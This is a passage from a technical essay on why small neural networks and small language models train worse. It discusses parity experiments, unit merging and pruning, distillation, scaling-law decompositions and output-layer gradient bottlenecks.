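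*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) provides a larger sample on a different task. Each input has 64 random bits and four control bits, which determine which of four groups to use. Each group contains four of the random bits, and the label is the parity of all the bits in the selected groups. When all four groups are selected, the network has to compute the parity of 16 bits.

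The networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. When every example used all four groups, none of 40 seeds learned the 16-bit task within two billion examples. When the data also included examples with only one group on, 27 of 40 seeds learned it, most of them within 200 million examples. Only a fifth of the mixed data used all four groups, so the networks trained solely on such examples had seen far more of them.

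Some runs succeeded, so this architecture can represent the 16-bit parity, and the 40 failures occurred because training did not find a solution within that budget. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the parity of each group and the second combines the four results. In line with this, networks with only one hidden layer succeeded less often, in 19 of 40 runs, and learned more slowly.

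They describe the task as fairly contrived, and a width of 128 is not tiny. The remedy also requires knowing which examples are hard or which simpler tasks make up the difficult one. Changing the mix of examples changes the training loss, so any comparison between the old and new training methods should use the original training examples.

### Training wide, then shrinking

The |x| network is the simplest example of training a wide network and then shrinking it. ReLU units whose weights have the same sign can be merged into one. For example, ReLU(0.3x) + ReLU(0.7x) = ReLU(x). A successful network of width 8 can therefore be reduced to width 2 without changing its output. One run at width 8 is as reliable as seven runs at width 2, but takes only about as much computation as four.

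Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, developed a version for networks with many inputs and several layers:

1. Train networks of increasing width until one reaches nearly zero loss.
2. Train several networks of that width from different seeds.
3. Collect the first-layer units of all these networks and group those with nearly the same input weights. Keep one unit from each large group.
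4. If there are more hidden layers, use the rebuilt layer's output as the new input, train a fresh set of networks on it, and repeat.
5. Fine-tune the resulting small network.

The method assumes that a small teacher network generated the labels. A wide student with zero loss must contain every teacher unit, possibly as several copies whose output weights add up to the original's. Its remaining units cancel each other or add something simple, such as a constant. These redundant units differ from seed to seed, but copies of the teacher's units keep reappearing, so grouping units across several networks works.

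Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 students with four hidden units on a teacher of the same size, and none reached zero loss. All the students that started with 8, 16 or 32 units and were merged back to four reached it. They then tried 150 teachers designed to be hard to learn, and recovered 118 of them from students four times as wide. Most of the recovered networks had the same number of units as their teacher, and seven had up to four extra. Teachers with many units per input were the hardest to recover.

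The 20 failures do not prove that restarts would have been a worse use of the computation, because they are consistent with a success rate of up to 14 per cent per run. Training 20 students of width 8 takes about as much computation as training 40 of width 4, and at a 14 per cent success rate, 40 narrow runs would almost certainly have included a success.

The results on handwritten digits are more impressive. The teacher, trained on MNIST, had three hidden layers of 30 units each, and the students were three times as wide. The rebuilt network had four more units than the teacher, all in the last hidden layer. Its loss was about a thousand times lower than that of similar-sized networks trained from random weights. In a separate test with one hidden layer, none of three pruning methods reached both the teacher's size and a low loss.

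Real data sets rarely come from a small network, so an exact small solution may not exist. A theorem in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ziyin, 2026) gives some reason for optimism when there are few inputs. It applies to smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, but not ReLU, and only over a range of inputs where the network's power series converges.

Near a given input, the derivatives up to some order $k$ describe a smooth function almost completely. With $d$ inputs there are

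$$D_k = \binom{d+k}{k}$$

such derivatives, and each hidden unit contributes one number to each of them. So at most $D_k$ units, with recalculated output weights, can reproduce the combined derivatives of any number of units. The rest can go. The error shrinks by a constant factor each time $k$ increases by one, and the required width does not otherwise depend on how wide the original layer was.

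With two inputs and $k = 10$, 66 units per layer are enough to match the derivatives. With ten inputs, the same $k$ requires 184,756, so the theorem gives no useful limit on width unless the data effectively vary in only a few directions. Wang and colleagues construct the small network from the trained wide one, but do not show that training from random weights could find it.

Pruning is the simplest way to shrink a network. Michaud and colleagues score each hidden unit by how much the loss changes when they remove it, delete the lowest-scoring units and then continue training. In their parity networks, accuracy usually dropped quickly when they pruned without further training. Another 1,000 training steps often restored it. Learning the task from scratch takes more steps than that, so the remaining weights must still have been useful.

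Training first with an extra penalty, $\lambda \sum_g \lVert\theta_g\rVert$, where $\theta_g$ contains all the weights of one unit, made it possible to remove more units. This penalty pushes whole units to zero instead of making every weight a little smaller. In tentative comparisons on MNIST and language models, pruning worked better than both distillation and training small networks from scratch.

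Inherited weights may matter less when the final network is still fairly large, as in the narrowed image networks that Liu, Sun and colleagues retrained successfully from new random weights.

Pruning needs a wide network to start from. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of width 10, 50, 100 and 1,000. Removing any weights from very small networks made their predictions worse. Somewhat larger networks improved slightly with light pruning, and large ones improved considerably with heavy pruning. Someone with a narrow network should therefore train a wider one first and then prune it.

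### Learning from a larger network's outputs

In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger teacher. For classification, the teacher supplies a probability for every class instead of a single correct answer. A temperature $\tau$ makes these probabilities more even:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 87, 12 and 2 per cent at $\tau = 1$, but 51, 31 and 19 per cent at $\tau = 4$. The softer probabilities give the student more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

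A student can fail to match its teacher because it is too small or because training gets stuck. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) separated these two causes by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. The teacher's own weights are then a perfect solution, so there is no representation error.

They used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They replaced batch normalisation with a method that stores no running averages, because two networks with identical weights could otherwise make different predictions. Student and teacher chose the same class for only 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and for 83 per cent after 5,000 passes. Adam did worse than stochastic gradient descent.

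Stanton and colleagues then started the student part of the way towards the solution, at

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student still ended at a poor solution. At 0.375, the loss fell to its lowest possible value and agreement was nearly 100 per cent. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. Over ten trials, agreement on test images was 77.1 per cent with those weights and 77.2 per cent with random ones.

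Given enough examples, a small convolutional student network learned to match the predictions of a teacher of the same design on more than 99 per cent of MNIST test images. On CIFAR-100, adding 50,000 synthetic images improved agreement between student and teacher on test images but lowered it to 95 per cent on the images used for training. With strong random changes to the colours and orientation of the images, training agreement fell to about 60 per cent.

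These results cast doubt on Cho and Hariharan's (2019) explanation, in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, that larger teachers often produced worse students because the students were too small to imitate their teachers. The table shows the ImageNet test error of an 18-layer student.

| Teacher | Distillation throughout | Distillation stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.24% | not applicable |
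| 18 layers | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| 34 layers | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| 50 layers | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Stopping distillation early and finishing training on the ordinary labels made every student better than one trained without a teacher. Stopping the teacher's training early also helped, but distilling through a medium-sized network did not.

The evidence that the students were too small is weaker. On CIFAR-10, a narrow student disagreed with a teacher three times as wide on 1.70 per cent of training images, and with a teacher eight times as wide on 1.69 per cent. On test images, it disagreed more with the wider teacher, at 7.01 per cent against 6.32. Because this gap appeared only on test images, it looks more like generalisation error than a lack of capacity.

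A student can also imitate its teacher well and still do badly if the teacher is wrong. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed a model in which the true labels depend on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. Strengthening that factor left the student's distance from the teacher unchanged but increased its error on the real task. They recommend tracking both the distance and the error.

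Hara and Hino attribute a student's failure to match its teacher to limited capacity, but Stanton and colleagues' experiment shows that optimisation error can also be the cause. One way to tell which is responsible is to repeat the distillation with a teacher of the student's own size. If the student still cannot match this teacher on the training data, it has a training problem.

More recent work also finds that students copy their teachers imperfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students never agreed completely with teachers of the same architecture. On small data sets, however, the students that agreed more also gained more from distillation. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares several pairs of residual networks on CIFAR-10. The larger students gained the most accuracy, but agreement was about the same for every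 pair.

Distillation can therefore help a student for reasons other than closer imitation of its teacher, and closer imitation can even hurt. Stanton and colleagues found that students sometimes had higher test accuracy than teachers with the same architecture, which would be impossible for perfect copies. Most of these studies measure agreement with the teacher or test accuracy, so there is little evidence on whether distillation lowers a narrow network's training loss on the original labels.

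### Which remedy to try first

If runs take only minutes and at least one seed has succeeded, the easiest option is to train with more seeds and keep the best run. Otherwise, the choice of method depends on how the network fails.

- If ReLU units are dead, switch to leaky ReLU or PReLU first. If most units are dead before training starts, redrawing the weights may be enough.
- If the remaining errors are mostly on one kind of example, show the network more of those examples early on, or add simpler versions of the task. Reduce their share on a fixed schedule.
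- If the units are alive and the errors have no obvious pattern, try the mirrored start with paired output weights, provided the network has a smooth activation and at least $2n/d$ hidden units. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary run.
- If that fails or does not apply, train a network two to four times as wide. If its loss is low, prune or merge its units and fine-tune the result. If the wide network gets stuck as well, the data or the optimiser is a more likely cause than the width.

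Distillation is the last method to try when the aim is to lower the training loss, because it adds a second optimisation problem that may be just as hard. It is worth trying earlier when a good teacher already exists and the aim is better test accuracy. In that case, Cho and Hariharan's results favour finishing the training on the ordinary labels.

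## Small language models

Researchers estimate how much a small language model's size raises its loss by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the final losses of many training runs. They rely on fitted formulas because nobody can set a useful language model's weights by hand or calculate its lowest possible loss. A typical law predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$, where a token is a word or part of a word.

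### Scaling laws as an error split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

They derived this form from an error split. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor of the next token, $f_N$ the best transformer with $N$ parameters, and $\bar f$ the model that training returns after one pass over $D$ tokens. Then

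$$\text{loss}(\bar f) = \text{loss}(f^*) + [\text{loss}(f_N) - \text{loss}(f^*)] + [\text{loss}(\bar f) - \text{loss}(f_N)].$$

The constant $E$ represents the loss of $f^*$. This loss is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^\alpha$ represents representation error. The term $B/D^\beta$ represents generalisation and optimisation error together, because in a single pass over the data, more tokens also mean more training steps.

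The derivation assumes that the last bracket depends only on $D$. Hoffmann and colleagues justify this with convergence rates for stochastic gradient descent that do not depend on the number of weights. Such rates come from convex problems, where training cannot get stuck. If small models get stuck more often, or at worse solutions, extra tokens will not remove the resulting extra loss, and it will be included in the fitted $A/N^\alpha$ term.

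The |x| network is an extreme example. With unlimited data, its average loss over many seeds falls 64-fold between width 2 and width 8. A curve that depends only on width would fit this decline well, and a reader could easily mistake the decline for a fall in representation error, which is zero at all these widths. A fitted $A/N^\alpha$ describes how one training recipe's results improve with size, so it does not rule out better weights at the smaller sizes.

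### One billion parameters and 20 billion tokens

The coefficients of Chinchilla, the best-known scaling law, have changed since 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published figure and refitted the same formula, and their fit was clearly better. The original fit had an optimisation error because the optimiser averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early.

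Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, changed the formula as well. They noticed that the additive law makes errors of several per cent when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power $k$, so that the loss above the floor is

$$L - E = \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^k.$$

With $k = 1$ this is the additive law. They did 134 training runs of their own and found $k \approx 0.31$, which means extra parameters help more when there is also more data.

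The table shows four fits applied to a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. For the coupled law, the size term is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, minus $E$.

| Fit | $E$ | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 2.53 |
| Refit, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Additive law, 2026 runs | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2.64 |
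| Coupled law, 2026 runs | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.39 | 2.64 |

The 2026 runs used different text from the 2022 runs, so fits can be compared only within each pair. Both fits in a pair predict almost the same total loss but divide it differently. In the 2026 pair, the size term is 0.44 in one fit and 1.12 in the other. The coupled law predicted the largest held-out runs better, with an average error of 0.7 per cent, against 5.2 per cent for the additive law. But Videau and colleagues warn that their data cannot distinguish a constant floor from a term that falls very slowly, because none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off.

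Under the 2024 refit, the model's loss is 0.71 above the floor, and half of that is the data term. With 500 billion tokens, the data term would fall to 0.11, just under a quarter of the excess that would remain. So a small model trained on relatively little text can improve a lot without becoming larger. We cannot tell from the refit how much of the other 0.36 is also avoidable.

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, divide the data term further. They treat training as descent on a bowl-shaped loss with infinitely many directions, ordered from steep to shallow. A model with $N$ parameters can move only along the $N$ steepest. The loss above the floor then has three parts:

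- an approximation term for the directions the model lacks
- a bias term for the distance it has not yet descended
- a variance term for the noise from small batches, which halves when the batch size doubles

Suppose each step removes a fraction $1/n$ of the remaining distance in direction $n$. After 1,000 steps, almost none of the loss in direction 10 remains, but about 13.5 per cent remains in direction 1,000. An extra parameter therefore reduces the loss appreciably only after enough steps, which is one possible reason why the effect of model size depends on the amount of data.

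This formula predicted losses better than the additive law did, at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. It could help someone decide whether a small model needs more steps or larger batches. However, a bowl has only one minimum, so if real models of a given size settle at poor solutions, the formula has no separate term for that loss, and the fit may assign it to the approximation term.

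### What a narrow output layer can represent

The output layer of a language model is a more specific possible source of optimisation error. The rest of the network, often called the backbone, turns the preceding text into a hidden state of $d$ numbers. The output layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$ to get one score, or logit, for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. A small model may have $d = 576$ and $V = 49{,}152$.

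If we stack the hidden states for many contexts into a matrix $H$, the logits are $HW^\top$. The rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most $d$. Let $A$ be the matrix of true log probabilities, with one row per context. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if $d$ is smaller than the rank of $A$ minus one, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context, whatever its weights. The paper proposes that $A$ has a high rank for natural language, so that a small $d$ causes representation error.

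More recent evidence suggests that the resulting error is small. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) counts which tokens follow given contexts in the training data, then searches for the logits of rank 2,560 that best fit those counts. This rank is the hidden dimension of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The logits match the counts far better than even the largest trained models do, so the output layer's rank accounts for little of the error in this sample. However, the search could choose any hidden state for each context, and a real backbone may be unable to produce those states. It is also unknown whether the match would stay as good with many more contexts.

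A language model needs only two hidden dimensions to give the most likely token its correct probability. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) place the tokens' output vectors at different points on a circle and point the hidden state at the most likely token's vector. As the hidden state gets longer, that token's probability rises from $1/V$ towards 1, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so some length gives exactly the right value. This does not guarantee correct probabilities for the other tokens. Two dimensions are also impractical, because with 131,072 tokens the hidden state would have to be billions of times longer than the output vectors to separate neighbouring points.

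### The gradient that the output layer discards

Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow output layer also makes training harder. For each prediction, the gradient with respect to the logits has $V$ entries, which are the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. Backpropagation through $W$ reduces this gradient to $d$ numbers before it reaches the rest of the network.

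Their argument compares two ranks. When gradient descent changes $W$ and $H$, each change alters the logits by a matrix of rank at most $d$ (for small steps), so the combined change has rank at most $2d$. The steepest way to lower the loss, if the logits could move freely, usually has a rank close to $V$. To see why, take contexts that each have only one observed next token, a different one each time. In the corresponding part of the gradient, each row has one negative entry, at the correct token, and positive entries elsewhere. With three tokens and uniform predictions, the rows are

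$$\left(-\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right), \quad \left(\tfrac13, -\tfrac23, \tfrac13\right), \quad \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, -\tfrac23\right).$$

They add up to zero but are otherwise independent, so the rank is two. With $V$ tokens, the rank is $V-1$. When $V-1$ is larger than $2d$, no gradient step can move the logits in exactly the steepest direction.

The rank argument does not show the size of the mismatch, so Godey and Artzi measured it in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The part of the logit gradient that cannot pass back through $W$ had 95 to 99 per cent of the full gradient's length. The part that does pass back had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 with the full gradient.

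These two measurements give nearly the same information. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the original, and the surviving part's length as a share of the original equals its cosine similarity to the original. The lost part is 95 per cent as long as the original when the cosine is 0.3, and 99.5 per cent as long when it is 0.1. A 95 per cent loss therefore leaves about 31 per cent of the length, not 5 per cent.

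Losing part of the gradient is not necessarily harmful. Changing the hidden state can move the logits only in directions that $W$ can produce. The discarded part of the gradient is at right angles to all of these directions, so no change to the hidden state could move the logits along it with the current $W$. The $d$ numbers that reach the backbone are still the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state.

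The size of the loss also depends mostly on the layer's shape. If $W$ were random, the surviving component would have about $\sqrt{d/V}$ of the original length. For a hidden dimension of 576 and a vocabulary of 49,152, that is 11 per cent, and the lost component, which is perpendicular to it, would have 99.4 per cent. In a later paper, Godey and Artzi report that trained output layers lose about as much as random ones, so the size of the loss is a poor measure of how well a model is learning.

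A better argument that the output matrix $W$ harms training is that a different $W$ could pass back much more of the gradient. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions capture about 70 per cent of it. But $W$ must also produce good predictions. Godey and Artzi also found that moving the logits along the direction that survives backpropagation through $W$ lowers the loss far less than moving them the same distance along the full gradient, although no model with this output layer can take the full-gradient step.

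*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) tests the effect of the backward pass separately by reducing only the rank of the gradient that goes to the backbone, while keeping the normal logits and the normal update to the output layer. If this slows training, the cause cannot be a loss of representation. The intervention still differs from the ordinary loss of gradient at the output layer, because it removes directions in which the hidden state could have moved. Murugan concludes that the experiments do not establish that the natural projection is a harmful bottleneck.

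### Training with a narrower output layer

To measure the effect on ordinary training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion parameters, each on about 11 billion tokens. The models had the same backbone, with six layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, and differed only in the output layer. They built this layer as a product of two matrices, which limited its rank to a chosen value between 32 and 4,096. The table shows the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks and the perplexity (lower is better) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

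| Output rank | Average score | LAMBADA perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 42.0 | 407 |
| 128 | 46.3 | 73 |
| 512 | 49.2 | 43 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 | 38 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 | 37 |

The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with rank 32, so it learned about 16 times faster. But rank 32 also limits what the model can represent, since the logits for every context must be combinations of the same 32 patterns, so the rank-32 model may have been approaching a higher minimum loss. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect on the gradient, so the factor of 16 is not a measure of optimisation error. The differences are also much smaller at the ranks that small models normally have, with the average score rising by only 1.5 points between ranks 512 and 4,096.

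### Learning to repeat a symbol

A cleaner test uses a task that the model can certainly represent. Godey and Artzi made up a language in which every sequence is a single randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end, so after the first symbol the model only has to copy. They trained a 30-layer transformer with a hidden dimension of 576 and 106 million non-embedding parameters on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols.

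The circle construction proves that suitable output weights exist, and with 576 dimensions the weights need not be extreme. Suppose the output vectors are random unit vectors and the hidden state is 20 times the vector for the current symbol. The correct symbol then has a logit of 20, while the others are mostly between −2 and 2. Even with 131,072 symbols, the correct one gets a probability of about 99.96 per cent.

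Training nevertheless became harder as the vocabulary grew. At the largest sizes, the models did not converge properly at any learning rate tried, and sharing weights between the input and output layers made little difference. Some models repeated the symbol a few times and then switched to others. Since good weights exist, this loss is not representation error.

It is less certain that the discarded gradient was the cause. Each run had 5,000 steps of 128 sequences, or 640,000 sequences. On average, each symbol is the subject of 625 sequences when the vocabulary has 1,024 symbols, but only about five when it has 131,072. Godey and Artzi point out that each symbol in the larger vocabulary still occurs about 300 times, but most of those occurrences are repeats within the same few sequences. A larger vocabulary therefore gives the model less varied practice with each symbol as well as compressing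 the gradient more. Increasing the number of sequences in proportion to the vocabulary would help separate the two explanations.

Godey and Artzi tried three ways to fix the problem without redesigning the output layer, but all of them made training slower. The methods were pushing $W$ towards orthogonality, penalising the mismatch between the actual and ideal logit updates, and sending the gradient back through fixed random weights.

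### An output layer that can copy

The redesign came in October 2026, when Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second output layer that copies tokens from the preceding text. It compares the current hidden state with the hidden states at earlier positions and gives each position a probability. If the same token appears at several positions, their probabilities add up. The final prediction is

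$$p = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{standard}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}},$$

where the model chooses $\lambda$ for each prediction. About 60 per cent of the tokens in their training text had already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so, so there is plenty to copy.

The copy layer also gives the gradient a second path back through the model. At position 100, this layer selects from 100 positions instead of 49,152 tokens, so much less of the gradient is lost. In a model with 135 million parameters, the standard output layer lost over 99 per cent of the gradient's length, while the copy layer lost as little as 15 per cent at early positions.

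The new models solved the repeated-symbol task at every vocabulary size, up to about 512,000 symbols, where the standard model reached only 34 per cent accuracy. If those runs were as long as the earlier ones, nearly a third of the 512,000 symbols never appeared in training. A copy layer can repeat a symbol without learning an output vector for it, so part of its advantage may be unrelated to the gradient.

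On ordinary text, the gains were smaller but consistent. At 1.7 billion parameters, the copy layer helped models with full attention reach the standard model's final loss 1.25 times faster. The speedup was twofold for models that could attend only to the last 256 tokens, but the copy layer also restored their access to older text. At 135 million parameters, it lowered the perplexity of full-attention models from 16.33 to 15.83 over three seeds, far more than the variation between seeds. The copy layer added about 3 per cent more computation at the 1.7-billion scale.

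A copy layer changes both what the model can represent and how it trains. To separate these effects, Godey and Artzi trained a version in which the copy layer still made predictions but sent no gradient to the backbone. All the losses are on held-out text.

| Model, 135 million parameters | Loss | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.794 | |
| With copy layer, gradient blocked | 2.786 | 0.008 |
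| With copy layer | 2.763 | 0.031 |

The two copy models can compute the same functions, so the difference of 0.023 between them cannot be representation error. This difference is strong evidence that the copy layer's gradient improves the backbone, but weaker evidence that the standard layer's gradient is inadequate, because blocking the gradient would probably weaken any new component that relies on the backbone's features.

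They also trained models on individual bytes. With only 257 possible outputs and a hidden dimension of 576, the standard layer discards no gradient. Adding the copy layer brought no improvement, although the model still used it. This fits the gradient explanation, but a small vocabulary also removes the limit on representation, and bytes repeat so often that copying one may be less informative than copying a whole token. Both control experiments used a single seed.

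By the 2024 refit, the size term for a model with 135 million parameters is about 0.72, so the copy layer's improvement of 0.031 recovers roughly 4 per cent of it. The two numbers come from different text and vocabularies, and another design might recover more, since this one can copy only tokens that have already appeared. So far, though, the output layer explains only a small part of why small models do worse than large ones.

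### Shrinking a large language model

Small language models made from large ones could provide more direct evidence. If a pruned or distilled model has a lower loss than a model of the same architecture trained from scratch, representation error cannot explain the difference.

The comparison depends on who pays for the large model. Suppose we want a model with one billion parameters and can also train a teacher with five billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the teacher's share would pay for another 500 billion tokens of training for the small model. The 2024 refit predicts these losses:

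| Model | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 |
| 1 billion parameters, 520 billion tokens | 2.28 |
| 5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (the teacher) | 2.22 |
| 1 billion parameters, unlimited tokens | 2.17 |

A distilled model with a loss of 2.40 would easily beat the small model trained on 20 billion tokens, but not a small model trained with the teacher's compute as well as its own. At a loss of 2.25, distillation would be the better use of the total compute, but the size term could still be pure representation error. Only a loss clearly below 2.17 would prove that some of that term is avoidable, and the margin is needed because the standard error of $E$ alone is 0.03. Even a perfect copy of this teacher would not reach such a loss, so the test requires a better teacher.

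Published results broadly agree with this accounting. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. If a teacher has to be trained for just one student, ordinary training is usually better. Videau and colleagues note that the paper used the same coupled formula to predict the losses of models trained without a teacher.

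Results for pruning are similar. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a model with 15 billion parameters down to 8 and 4 billion and retrained the smaller models with the original as teacher. This took up to 40 times fewer tokens per model than training from scratch, and scores on a broad knowledge test were up to 16 per cent higher. The total compute for all three models fell by a factor of 1.8, about what one would expect from training 15 billion parameters instead of 27 billion (15 + 8 + 4). Producing only the 8-billion model this way would have taken nearly twice as much compute as training it directly on the same number of tokens.

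Results from distillation and pruning show that a small model can perform much better than an ordinary training run of moderate length would suggest, but not that the ordinary run was stuck. A teacher's probabilities and the weights that survive pruning carry information from all the text the large model was trained on. The small model therefore benefits from more data than it processes itself, and its advantage may be a reduction in generalisation error.

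A fairer test would train both small models on the same text, including all of the teacher's training data, and continue with the ordinary next-token loss until each model's loss stops falling. If the model that began with pruned weights still had the lower loss, the difference would be optimisation error. If both models reached the same loss, the large model would only have made training faster.
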